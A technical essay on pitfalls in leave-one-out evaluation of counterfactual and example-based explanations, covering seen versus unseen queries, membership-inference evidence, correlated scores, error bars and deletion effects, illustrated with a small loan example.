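"Why did the bank refuse me?" and "Why does the model predict a refusal?" can have different answers. This difference isn't visible with a fixed model that has memorised its training data, because its predictions always match the recorded decisions. In the refitted run with eight applicants, the prediction differs from the recorded decision for the applicants at 8.2 and 9, so the evaluator has to decide which of the two to explain.

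The evaluator can explain the model's prediction. The refitted model grants the loan to the applicant at 8.2, and a counterfactual would have to fall below 5, a distance of 3.2. It refuses the loan to the applicant at 9, and the counterfactual is at 7.6, a distance of 1.4. The evaluator can instead explain the recorded outcome, but the model already predicts the opposite outcome for both applicants, so the distance is zero. A third option is to leave both applicants out of the evaluation.

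| Evaluation | Mean distance to the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.55 |
| Refitted, explaining predictions | 1.84 |
| Refitted, explaining the record | 1.26 |
| Refitted, without the two errors | 1.68 |

Refitting can therefore raise or lower the mean, depending on a choice that many papers don't report. The zeros are the most misleading, because they look like perfect counterfactuals even though the model failed to reproduce the decision.

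The right option depends on who made the decision. If the model made it, the only decision to explain is the model's prediction. If loan officers made it and the model only imitates them, the model cannot be used to explain why a misclassified applicant was refused. It would be better to count such a case as a failure of coverage than to give it a distance.

Real models can have far more of these cases. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) reports training and test accuracy for neural networks on six datasets. Subtracting each accuracy from 100% gives the share of queries for which the predicted label differs from the recorded one.

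| Dataset | Features | Seen queries | Unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 0% | 25% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 2% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 3% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 3,072 | 7% | 47% |
| Hospital (readmission of diabetics) | 127 | 36% | 39% |
| Adult (incomes) | 104 | 15% | 15% |

On CIFAR-100, a fixed-model evaluation would consist almost entirely of correct predictions, although the model is wrong about most new images. On Adult, using training instances as queries would make no visible difference. (Adult's 104 features are its 14 original ones converted to binary form.) A large gap between training and test accuracy is an easily checked sign that seen queries may be a poor substitute for unseen ones.

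### Evidence from privacy attacks

Most direct comparisons of explanations for seen and unseen queries come from privacy research. In a *membership inference attack*, an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. If the attacker can do this from explanations alone, the explanations for seen and unseen queries must differ.

Shokri and colleagues tested explanations that list how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each feature. Near a decision boundary, the output changes steeply, so these values tend to be large and uneven. Their attack measures the variance of the values and classifies a record as training data if the variance is below a threshold. For each dataset, they drew four separate samples, trained a model on half of each, and repeated this 25 times, which gave 100 attacks. Half of the records in each attack were training data,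 so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The attack worked on Purchase and Texas. It failed on the images, where the variance differs too much from one picture to the next, and it did no better than guessing on Hospital and Adult. The Hospital and Adult results fit the accuracy table, since the models for those two datasets had hardly overfitted. On synthetic data, the link between explanations and membership was almost absent with up to about 100 features and clear with 1,000 to 10,000.

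Shokri and colleagues also looked at explanations that return the training records with the most influence on a prediction. For logistic regression models trained on about 2,000 records, they measured how often a training record was the top explanation of its own prediction. This happened for 10% of the records in Adult, 16% in a set of dog and fish photographs, and 33% in Hospital. The figure was 64% for pictures of birds, which made up 0.6% of the photographs. The model's dependence on a query therefore varies a lot, and refitting may matter most for unusual instances.

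#### Distance to the counterfactual

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether seen queries lie farther from their counterfactuals, as the threshold example implies. They trained neural networks on 5,000 records from each of three datasets and generated counterfactuals with three methods. SCFE follows the formula of Wachter and colleagues, GS searches at random around the query, and CCHVAE searches among the outputs of a generative model trained to produce realistic data.

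They report the attack's AUC and balanced accuracy, both of which evaluators can interpret directly. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a random seen query lies farther from its counterfactual than a random unseen one, so 50% means no difference. Balanced accuracy can be used to calculate how much coverage can differ. If a counterfactual counts as acceptable only within some distance, the gap in coverage between seen and unseen queries is the attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate at that distance, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The last column below uses this conversion and assumes that Pawelczyk and colleagues reported balanced accuracy at the best threshold.

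| Dataset | Method | Seen query farther from its counterfactual | Largest gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SCFE | 50% | 2 points |
| Adult | GS | 50% | 3 points |
| Adult | CCHVAE | 50% | 1 point |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | SCFE | 59% | 18 points |
| HELOC | GS | 54% | 8 points |
| HELOC | CCHVAE | 49% | 9 points |
| Diabetes | SCFE | 51% | 2 points |
| Diabetes | GS | 50% | 3 points |

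CCHVAE found no counterfactuals for the Diabetes data. The small gaps may be noise, since choosing the best threshold afterwards will nearly always produce some gap. The 18-point gap for HELOC is harder to dismiss and could change the conclusion of a coverage study.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran a stronger attack, which compares each distance with those from *shadow models* that the attacker trains on similar data. For CCHVAE, the attack worked only after they reversed it to treat a short distance as a sign of membership, and it then reached an AUC of 0.68 on HELOC. They suggest that generative models tend to produce instances close to their own training data, and that this outweighs the effect of the boundary.

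On the same data and seen queries, a fixed-model evaluation could overstate SCFE's distances and understate CCHVAE's, and so rank the two methods in the wrong order. This is worse for comparing methods than a bias in the same direction for both.

The number of features mattered, as Shokri and colleagues also found. In synthetic data with 150 features, a larger neural network made the stronger attack much more successful, but with 50 features it did not. All three real datasets had fewer than 50 features.

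#### More recent results

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of privacy attacks through explanations, nine of them on membership. They conclude that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe, and they insist on comparing each attack with the same attack without explanations. That comparison is the right test of whether explanations add to a privacy risk. An evaluator, however, is concerned with whether explanations score differently for seen and unseen queries, which they may do even if the predictions alone reveal membership.

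In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the stronger distance attack with four datasets and four counterfactual methods. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51, which is close to guessing. The two exceptions were both on COMPAS, where the AUC was 0.57 for SCFE and 0.65 for DiCE. For SCFE on HELOC, where Pawelczyk and colleagues had found a difference, the AUC was 0.47.

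These results are hard to interpret because the procedure printed in the paper classes a query with an unusually *long* distance as unseen, which is the opposite of the original reasoning. The algorithm printed by Pawelczyk and colleagues has the same slip, but their text makes the intended direction clear. If the code of Babaei and colleagues followed the printed version, an AUC of 0.47 would mean that seen queries were slightly farther away, and 0.65 that they were closer.

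When sampling unseen records for their own attack, Babaei and colleagues excluded any that matched a training record. COMPAS contains many identical records, so the remaining unseen queries would have had unusually rare profiles. If the distance attack used the same sample, some of the difference on COMPAS could come from how rare the profiles are rather than from whether the model was trained on them.

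In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) also studied membership attacks that use counterfactuals, but they left out the simple distance attack because its success depends strongly on the counterfactual generator and on how the features are scaled. An evaluator therefore can't take the size of the effect from another paper and subtract it.

For neural networks on tables with a few dozen features, the difference between seen and unseen queries is often small. This doesn't show that the difference is small for fully grown forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers, which memorise labels no matter how few features there are. None of these attacks on counterfactual distance was tested on such a model.

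### The case for the fixed model

The bank uses the fixed model, which gives it one large advantage over a refitted one. Suppose the bank explains its decision to the applicant at 4 with a model refitted without that applicant. The refitted model's threshold is 4.5, so the bank tells the applicant that a score of 4.6 would be enough. The applicant reaches 4.6, applies again, and is refused again because the real threshold is 5.

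An institution may well have to explain decisions about people in its own records. For example, a bank that rescores its existing customers every year to set their credit limits is applying its model to queries it was trained on. The fixed model gives the right explanation for those customers because the bank used that model's confidence to make the decision, even if that confidence was inflated.

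This argument is weaker for the original loan decision. The applicant at 4 entered the training data only after being refused the loan, so an earlier model or a loan officer made that decision. Explaining it with the current model would be wrong whether or not the bank refits, so the bank would need to keep the old model.

Refitting also makes the average describe the training procedure together with the explanation method. The mean of 16/7 comes from three thresholds, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and the bank would never use two of them. With $n$ instances there can be up to $n$ different models, each used for one query. Such an average is useful to a researcher who wants to recommend the method to other banks, but less useful to an auditor of this bank's model.

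### Retraining changes explanations anyway

Many training procedures involve randomness, such as in the starting weights of a neural network or the bootstrap samples of a forest, so two models trained on identical data can produce different explanations for the same query. A difference between fixed and refitted scores may therefore be due partly to this randomness and partly to the missing query.

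In her bachelor thesis, *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) measured this variation. She trained five models on the same hospital data with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The models differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines all the random choices. She generated the counterfactuals with DiCE.

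| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual also works on the other models | 0.65 |
| Models change the same features | 0.51 |
| Changes to shared features go in the same direction | 0.81 |
| Changes to shared features are of similar size | 0.85 |

So about a third of the counterfactuals failed on another model trained on the same data. These figures are weak evidence, since they come from a student project that used one dataset and one generating method. Some of the variation might also come from DiCE, which can search at random. But if the true figure is near a third, removing one instance among thousands would be a minor disturbance by comparison.

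Keeping the seed the same for every refit is sensible but does not fully solve the problem. The seed determines which row numbers go into each bootstrap sample. When the evaluator deletes row 4, row 5 takes its place, so many of the samples contain different people and the whole forest changes.

A better check is to train several models on the full dataset with different seeds and measure how much each query's score varies between them. If refitting without a query changes its score by no more than that, the evaluator can't distinguish the effect of removal from chance. For a clearer estimate, the evaluator can train $r$ models with the query and $r$ without it, and compare the average scores. This takes $r$ training runs on the full dataset and $nr$ for the refitted models, so it is realistic only for small models or a sample of queries.

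### Ways to test unseen queries

| Design | Models trained | Model that the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-model leave-one-out | 1 | the model in use | every query is seen |
| Refitted leave-one-out | *n* | *n* models, each close to the one in use | cost and random variation |
| Separate test set | 1 | one model trained on less data | fewer queries |
| Refitting by fold | *k* | *k* models trained on less data | depends on the split |
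| Out-of-bag trees | 1 | a smaller forest for each query | only for models built from bootstrap samples |

A *separate test set* is the simplest option. Babaei and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing the model, and generated counterfactuals for the remaining 20%. This gave them a single, usable model that had not been trained on any of the queries. It also left 40% of the data out of training, which hardly matters with 199,665 records but would matter with 392.

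*Refitting by fold* makes every instance an unseen query with only $k$ rounds of training, but it removes several instances at once. If the applicants at 3 and 4 are in the same fold, the threshold moves to 4, and the applicant at 4 lies exactly on it. If those at 4 and 6 are in the same fold, the threshold stays at 5, midway between 3 and 7, and neither applicant's distance from it changes. Repeating the evaluation with different random splits shows how much the result depends on which instances share a fold.

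With a forest, the evaluator can leave out a query without any training beyond the original run. An *out-of-bag prediction* for a query uses only the trees whose bootstrap samples did not include it, which is about 184 trees in a forest of 500. Each of these trees was trained on random draws from the other $n-1$ instances, so together they form a smaller version of the forest that refitting without the query would have produced.

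A generating method has to classify every candidate it constructs as well as the query, and it should use the same 184 trees for all of them. Software usually provides out-of-bag predictions only for training instances, so the evaluator has to select the trees by hand. If the query gets an out-of-bag prediction and the candidates go through the full forest, the predictions come from different models, and a candidate could get a different class from the query even if their features are identical.

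Very small forests can also leave some queries with no trees, because every tree trained on them. With ten trees, the chance of this for a given query is $0.632^{10}$, or about 1%. Noise is a larger problem, because the boundary from so few trees is unstable.

*Differential privacy* would limit the difference at its source. It adds carefully calibrated noise so that no single record can change the probability of any result by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that if the whole process of producing a counterfactual satisfies this, the balanced accuracy of any membership attack is at most

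$$\frac12+\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

By the same conversion as before, coverage for seen and unseen queries can differ by at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is 10 percentage points when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 63 when $\varepsilon=1$. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained models with values of $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 10, where the bound is very weak, although the real gap may be much smaller. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate and can move its decision boundary, so adding it is a poor choice if the only aim is a cleaner evaluation.

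Reporting seen and unseen queries side by side is probably the most informative option. The evaluator sets aside a test set, trains one model on the rest, and explains two random samples of equal size, one from the training data and one from the test set. For both samples, the method draws its explanations from the training data, leaving out each seen query while explaining it. Because the model is the same for both samples, neither refitting nor seeds can cause the difference between their results.

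The same report should give the model's accuracy on each sample and state whether the explanations concern the recorded label or the prediction. If the scores for seen and unseen queries are close, the evaluator has some justification for running fixed-model leave-one-out on the full dataset. If they are far apart, the evaluator should use the score for unseen queries for future applicants, though the score for seen queries still applies to customers already on file.

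## Why the scores are not independent, and what that does to averages and error bars

To judge whether the scores for seen and unseen queries are close, an evaluator needs to know how much each average could vary by chance. The usual formula treats the *n* scores as independent. In a leave-one-out run they are not, because each instance is a query once and may also be the explanation for any number of other queries.

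### Seven queries, two explanations

In the loan example, the applicant at 6 is the nearest unlike neighbour of all four refused applicants, and the applicant at 4 is the nearest unlike neighbour of all three successful ones, so the seven counterfactuals come from two people. If the applicant at 6 had scored 6.5, five of the seven distances would have been 0.5 longer, including this applicant's own.

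To see how much depends on each person, we can delete them from the data and run the whole evaluation again.

| Applicant deleted | Mean distance to the nearest unlike neighbour |
|---|---|
| nobody | 24/7 = 3.43 |
| 1 | 19/6 = 3.17 |
| 2 | 20/6 = 3.33 |
| 3 | 21/6 = 3.50 |
| 4 | 25/6 = 4.17 |
| 6 | 26/6 = 4.33 |
| 7 | 21/6 = 3.50 |
| 9 | 19/6 = 3.17 |

Without the applicant at 6, the refused applicants have to use the one at 7, so each of their distances grows by 1. Deleting the applicant at 4 has almost as large an effect. Deleting anyone else only removes that person's distance from the average.

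Methods that pick the most distant instance of the query's class also share explanations. Each of the four refused applicants is explained by the applicant who scored 1 or the one who scored 4. These explanations lie at the edge of the data, so one unusual record can change the results a lot. Suppose the bank grants a loan to an eighth applicant, who scored 30. The mean distance to the most distant instance of the same class jumps from 2.57 to 12.75. Collecting more data doesn't reliably fix this, since a larger dataset is more likely to contain such a record.

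A paper could report this sharing briefly by stating how many distinct instances serve as explanations and how often the method uses each one.

| | Nearest unlike neighbour | Most distant instance of the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct explanations | 2 | 4 |
| Uses of each | 4, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Chance that two different queries share one | 43% | 14% |

For thousands of queries, the number of distinct explanations and the counts for the ten most popular would probably be enough.

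The count is less useful for generating methods, which can construct a new instance for every query. Their explanations may all differ but still depend on the same part of the decision boundary. In the loan example, the applicants at 4 and 6 set the threshold at 5, and every synthetic counterfactual lies just across it.

### How far off the usual error bar can be

The *standard error* of an average is the typical amount by which it would vary from one dataset to another of the same size. The usual estimate is

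$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For the seven distances to nearest unlike neighbours, $s$ is 1.27 and the standard error is 0.48.

The deletion table provides another estimate, called the *jackknife*. Write $\bar\theta_{(i)}$ for the mean after deleting applicant $i$ and $\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}$ for the average of those seven means. Then

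$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}_{\text{jack}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar\theta_{(i)}-\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}\big)^2}$$

The jackknife gives 1.07 because deleting the applicants at 4 and 6 also changes other people's distances. If each deletion removed only the deleted applicant's own distance, the jackknife would give exactly 0.48, the same as the usual formula. For the most distant instance of the same class, the usual formula gives 0.20 and the jackknife gives 0.64.

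I wouldn't trust either jackknife figure to two decimal places, because there are only seven applicants and the jackknife can be unreliable when results depend on a few extreme instances. But the error bar may be half or a third of its proper length, which is a serious problem.

Bates and colleagues write out the variance of a *k*-fold average, following Bengio and Grandvalet, in terms of three numbers: the variance of one score, the covariance of two scores in the same fold, and the covariance of two scores in different folds. In leave-one-out no two queries share a fold, so the second number drops out:

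$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{a_1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,a_3$$

Here $a_1$ is the variance of a score and $a_3$ is the covariance between two scores. The usual formula estimates only the first part. If the correlation between two scores is $\rho=a_3/a_1$, the true variance is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times as large as $a_1/n$. With 1,000 queries, a correlation of 0.001 roughly doubles the variance, yet is too small to notice by looking at the scores.

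Sharing is not always this harmful. In the larger file of 1,000 evenly spaced applicants, 500 refused applicants share the lowest successful one, but deleting that person lengthens each of their distances by only 0.008, because the next successful applicant is close. The jackknife standard error is then only about 2% larger than the usual one. In data with many features, the problem will probably persist at larger dataset sizes, because the gaps between instances shrink slowly as the dataset grows.

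The right error bar also depends on what it is meant to describe. If the bank sets aside a random test set and keeps its file and model fixed, each test query's score depends only on that query, so the scores are independent and the usual formula is right for future applicants to this bank. That formula doesn't cover how the result would change at another bank with different customers on file. If the bank only wants to describe the people already on file, it has no sampling error to report, because it has scored all of them.

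### What the theory of cross-validation covers

Most of the theory on this concerns prediction error. Bates and colleagues simulated a case with 90 observations and 1,000 features, in which the usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

An evaluator can't fix this with a better analysis of the same scores. As Bates and colleagues report, Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of *k*-fold cross-validation can't provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance. The loan example suggests why. If the lowest successful applicant happens to be at 6 when the typical bank would have one at 5.5, all four refused applicants' distances are 0.5 too long. The differences between those four distances stay the same, so an evaluator can't use them to detect the error.

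The usual estimate is not too small in every case. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate an observation's effect when it is the test case from its effect when it helps to train models for other test cases. To a first approximation, the variance of a *k*-fold or leave-one-out average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\approx\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma_0}{n}$$

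Here $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance from the first role, $\sigma_T^2$ the variance from the second, and $\gamma_0$ the covariance between them. The usual formula captures only $\sigma_V^2$. The other two terms vanish in the limit when the evaluator reports the same smooth loss the model was trained to minimise, as with logistic regression and log-loss. Otherwise their sum can be positive or negative, because $\gamma_0$ can be negative.

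For explanation distances, there is some reason to expect a positive $\gamma_0$. The applicant at 6 has a short distance as a query and also gives other applicants short distances. With the most distant instance as the explanation, people at the edge have long distances as queries and also give others long distances. The two roles push the average in the same direction, so the usual standard error is more likely to be too small than too large.

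This argument by analogy has two weak points. O'Connell and Speiser assume that a model is never tested on an observation it was trained on. This is true of leave-one-out with refitting but not of the fixed-model version. Their approximation also requires the joint effects of several observations to be small. They note that these effects are larger when a prediction depends on only a few training observations, as is the case for a retrieved explanation, which depends on one.

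They also challenge the common claim that leave-one-out has high variance because its training sets overlap so much. Under conditions they consider typical, it has the smallest variance of any *k*-fold design. That is a good reason to use leave-one-out for the average, but it doesn't correct the error bar.

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 for evaluations that repeatedly split the data at random. As O'Connell and Speiser set it out, it replaces $\hat\sigma^2/S$ with

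$$\hat\sigma^2\left(\frac1S+\frac qp\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of splits, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of their results, and $q$ and $p$ are the shares of data for testing and training. With ten splits and 10% of the data for testing, the standard error becomes 1.45 times as large. More splits make the first term shrink but leave the second, so an evaluator can't drive the error to zero by splitting the same data again and again.

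The correction relies on a guess about how strongly the splits' results are correlated, and O'Connell and Speiser show that it can err in either direction. It was also not designed for leave-one-out. With $S=n$ and one query per split, it would roughly double the variance for every method. In the loan example, however, the jackknife variance was almost five times the usual variance for counterfactuals and ten times for the most distant instances.

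| Result | What it covers | Does it apply to explanation scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance between scores changes the variance of their average | any scores | yes, directly |
| One run provides no unbiased estimate of its variance | prediction error in *k*-fold cross-validation | by argument, since a shared shift is just as hard to detect |
| The missing terms can have either sign | prediction error with refitted models | by argument, for refitted runs only |
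| Correction for repeated random splits | prediction error averaged over splits | by argument, for repeated test sets but not leave-one-out |
| Cross-validation estimates the average error over many training sets | least-squares regression | not clearly, since the proof uses a special property of least squares |

### Removing a query also moves its class

Leave-one-out can shift the scores themselves, as well as making their error bars too short. Some scores compare an instance with the average of its class. Let the query $x$ belong to a class of $m$ instances with mean $\mu$. Without the query, the mean is

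$$\mu_{-x}=\frac{m\mu-x}{m-1}\qquad\text{so}\qquad x-\mu_{-x}=\frac{m}{m-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

The query's distance to its class mean therefore grows by a factor of $m/(m-1)$. The refused applicants have a mean of 2.5, which is 1.5 from the applicant at 1. Without that applicant, the mean is 3 and the distance is 2. The distance to the other class's mean doesn't change, so every query looks less typical of its own class than before.

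The larger distance is appropriate for a new applicant, who would not have contributed to the mean either. But it causes a problem when an evaluator compares classes of different sizes. The factor is 1.25 in a class of five and 1.002 in a class of 500, so members of rare classes will look more unusual than members of common ones partly because their classes are small.

Removing the query can have the opposite effect on explanations. In their 2023 benchmark, Aryal and Keane scored a semi-factual partly by its distance to the query's class, counting shorter distances as better. If the applicant at 1 is the query and the semi-factual is at 4, removing the query moves the class mean from 2.5 to 3 and cuts the semi-factual's distance from 1.5 to 1. Removal therefore favours methods that pick explanations on the far side of the class from the query. The shift is proportional to $1/(m-1)$, so it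 should rarely matter in classes of a hundred or more.

#### When a tiny shift reverses a ranking

The class balance shifts in a similar way, which can have surprisingly large effects in prediction. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe a model that ignores the features and always predicts the share of positive cases in its training data. If a granted loan counts as positive, the model predicts 0.50 when the held-out applicant was refused, because three of the remaining six got loans. It predicts 0.33 when the held-out applicant got a loan, because only two of the remaining six did.

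So this model gives every successful applicant a lower prediction than every refused one. Its AUC, the chance that a random successful applicant ranks above a random refused one, is 0. A model that predicts the negative of the training share gets a perfect AUC of 1, although it uses none of the applicants' features either. With $N$ instances, the predictions for successful and refused applicants differ by only $1/(N-1)$, but the AUC depends only on their order.

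Real models often do something similar when they have little to learn from, because they fall back on the class balance. Austin and colleagues tested three kinds of model on random features and random labels, where a fair evaluation should give an AUC of 0.50.

| Model | Mean AUC on random data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with regularisation | 0.23 |
| Random forest | 0.48 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.48 |

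Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small. With the strongest penalties, logistic regression scored 0. An evaluator who chose the penalty by leave-one-out would tend to pick one that is too weak.

Their remedy is to also remove a random training instance from the class opposite to the query's, so that the class balance is the same in every round. On 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 instances, the median AUC for logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalyses of medical studies the gains were much smaller, for instance from 0.817 to 0.833.

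This bias arises in predictions, but an explanation score that uses a refitted model's probabilities could have it too. This is most likely if the evaluator ranks different queries by those probabilities, for example to find the least certain decisions. Mean distances should be less affected, because they don't turn a tiny shift into a reversed ranking. A fixed model doesn't have the problem, since its training data never changes.

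Rebalancing works better for the model than for the reference set. If the evaluator also removes the extra instance from the reference set, the applicant at 4 has a one-in-three chance of losing the counterfactual at 6. The expected mean distance to the nearest unlike neighbour, over all seven applicants, would rise from 3.43 to about 3.73, so removing the instance would introduce a new bias.

The random baseline depends on whether the reference set includes the query. Picking an explanation at random from the whole loan file, including the query, gives one of the query's own class 51% of the time on average. Excluding the query lowers this to 43%. A method that finds the right class 48% of the time could therefore look worse or better than chance, depending on which baseline the evaluator uses.

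### Dense regions, large datasets and mean ranks

A leave-one-out average gives each row the same weight, so people and kinds of case with more rows count for more. Suppose the applicant at 1 applies ten times with the same score. The file now has 16 rows, and the mean distance to the nearest unlike neighbour rises from 3.43 to 4.31. The usual standard error falls from 0.48 to 0.28, even though the extra rows add no new applicants.

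If those ten rows belong to one customer, the evaluator should average their scores first and then average over customers, which brings the mean back to 3.43.

Near-duplicates that belong to different people are harder to handle. If the bank gets many applicants with scores near 1, they should count more in a forecast for next year's applicants. To find out whether the method works across the whole range of scores, it would be better to divide the range into bands and report each band separately. Grouping similar people to reduce their weight requires a cut-off for similarity, and the result may depend on that cut-off.

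The same choice arises between datasets. The seven datasets Aryal and Keane used in 2023 ranged from 392 diabetes records to 39,239 loans. In a pooled average over all queries, the loans would count 100 times as much as the diabetes records. Aryal and Keane instead ranked the five methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, which gives every dataset the same weight and makes one diabetes record count as much as 100 loans.

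A pooled average describes a typical query in this collection, which is mostly loans and incomes, while a mean rank describes a typical dataset. Both weightings are valid, but the mean rank is probably more useful for a recommendation to other researchers, as long as they remember that it rests on seven datasets, not 107,462 queries.

The most distant neighbour method produced the farthest semi-factuals on four of only seven datasets. If all five methods were equally good and the datasets were independent, some method would still come first on at least four datasets about 17% of the time. The datasets are also less varied than their number suggests, since four of them are about credit. The method's design is a better reason to believe the result than this count is.

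Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a method that wins narrowly on four datasets and loses badly on three can come out ahead. They also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Three of the five methods were variants of the same basic idea, KLEOR, so a method that did slightly worse than that idea could drop three places. Publishing the result for every dataset, as Aryal and Keane did, lets readers choose their own weights.

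### Deleting the people behind an explanation

The influence of a few instances matters outside evaluations too, because people can ask a company to delete their data. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) studied how such requests affect advice that other people have already received. They use *recourse* to mean a counterfactual that tells somebody how to get a better outcome.

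In the loan example, the bank tells the four refused applicants that a score just above 5 is enough. If the applicant at 6 then asks the bank to delete their record and the bank retrains its model, the threshold moves to 5.5 and the advice becomes wrong for all four. If the bank had used the real applicant at 6 as the counterfactual, a score of 6 would still be enough, but the bank could no longer show anyone that record.

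Pawelczyk and colleagues define two measures of such changes. *Outcome instability* is the change in the model's output at the old advice:

$$\Delta=\big|f_{\text{old}}(x'_{\text{old}})-f_{\text{new}}(x'_{\text{old}})\big|$$

When the output is yes or no, $\Delta$ is 1 if the advice has stopped working and 0 otherwise. *Action instability* is the distance between the old advice and the advice derived from the new model. In the example it is 0.5.

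For least-squares regression there is an exact formula for how the coefficients change when person $i$ leaves the training data:

$$d_i=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{r_i}{1-h_{ii}}$$

$X$ is the table of everyone's features, and $x_i$ is person $i$'s row. The residual $r_i$ is the error in the model's prediction for that person, and the leverage $h_{ii}$ measures how unusual their features are. The output at the old advice can change by at most the length of the advice's feature vector times the length of the longest $d_i$. Removing a person can therefore change this output most when their features are unusual and the model fits them badly.

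The experiments used data on law students and on home equity loans. Anyone below the median score needed recourse, and the advice had to bring them up to the median. To find the most damaging deletions, Pawelczyk and colleagues tried removing each training point, kept the worst choice, and repeated the search with that point gone. In the results, about five deletions were enough to invalidate up to 95% of the advice from linear models, and about nine did the same for an approximation to very wide neural networks. (The abstract says two deletions and the list of contributions says one, so the exact number is best treated with caution.)

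These are worst cases. Random deletions did far less damage, which is consistent with the loan example. There, deleting the applicant at 6 invalidates all the advice to refused applicants, but none of the other six deletions affects its validity, so a random deletion has a one in seven chance of invalidating the advice. The advice in the experiments was also fragile because it aimed for exactly the score at which the outcome changes, so a slight fall in the model's outputs can invalidate much of it at once.

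Later work has tried to build explanations that remain valid after retraining. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*, generate counterfactuals that hold under the worst possible deletions of training data, with proofs for linear models and some non-linear ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Forel and colleagues for random forests, which requires an explanation to have a high probability of remaining valid despite the randomness of retraining.

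More stable advice is usually harder to follow. The bank could tell every refused applicant to reach 9, and no single deletion would make that advice fail, but the applicant at 4 would have to gain five points instead of one. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) argues that published robustness scores for counterfactual methods are not comparable, and proposes testing every method on the same set of changed models. It also reports coverage, distance and validity on the original model alongside robustness, so a reader would see the larger distances that the "reach 9" strategy requires.

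### Error bars that allow for sharing

#### Paired comparisons

When two methods explain the same queries, the evaluator can subtract one method's score from the other's on each query and analyse the differences. This removes the variation between easy and hard queries. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that comparing two prediction models is, in some sense, easier than estimating either model's error.

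Pairing doesn't remove the dependence, though. In the loan example, every applicant's nearest unlike neighbour is almost exactly 1 farther away than a synthetic counterfactual just across the boundary. The seven differences hardly vary, so the usual standard error is practically zero and the result will be overwhelmingly significant on any test. Yet all seven differences come from two gaps, between 5 and 6 and between 4 and 5.

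If we delete the applicant at 6 and keep the threshold at 5, the mean difference rises from 1 to 1.67. The jackknife standard error over all seven deletions is 0.65. The synthetic counterfactuals are closer in this dataset, but we can't estimate very precisely how much closer they would be at another bank.

#### Resampling the whole dataset

Resampling can estimate the variation between datasets, provided it changes the reference set as well as the queries. Many published intervals come from resampling only the queries. Emekçi computed intervals for her robustness measures from 5,000 resamples of the patients. These intervals show how the results might vary with other patients, but give little indication of how they would vary with five other random seeds or another hospital dataset. *LoRIF* (2026), which tests a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, also resamples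 its 487 queries but keeps the same 1,024 training sequences.

The evaluator can draw bootstrap samples of the whole dataset, like the samples used to train a forest's trees. The evaluator then has to remove every copy of the query, and the reference set contains fewer distinct instances. The applicant at 6 is missing from 34% of such samples.

Drawing half of the dataset without replacement avoids the copies. The evaluator draws many random halves, runs the full leave-one-out procedure on each, and takes the standard deviation of the resulting means. For an ordinary average of independent scores, this matches the usual standard error for the full dataset, because the overlap between the halves offsets the extra variation from having half as much data. For shared explanations, it is only an approximation. Counterfactuals are also farther away in a smaller reference set, which shifts the means,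 so only their spread is useful.

Each run also has to repeat the rebuilding step, which can be very slow. A half-sized dataset needs about a quarter of the distance computations, so 200 halves take about as long as 50 full runs. Aryal and Keane's benchmark took 40 hours, so 50 runs of it would take 2,000 hours. Simple retrieval is much faster if the scale is fixed in advance, because the program can compute all the distances once and look them up for each half.

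No amount of resampling can correct a biased file, since every half of it will tend to have the same bias.

#### Deletion tests

A full jackknife needs *n* new evaluations, but an evaluator can learn a lot by deleting only the instances used most often as explanations. In the loan example, deleting the applicants at 4 and 6 one at a time raises the mean from 3.43 to 4.17 or 4.33. The evaluator should also delete some random instances and report both results, so that readers can see how much the mean depends on a few instances and how much an ordinary deletion changes it.

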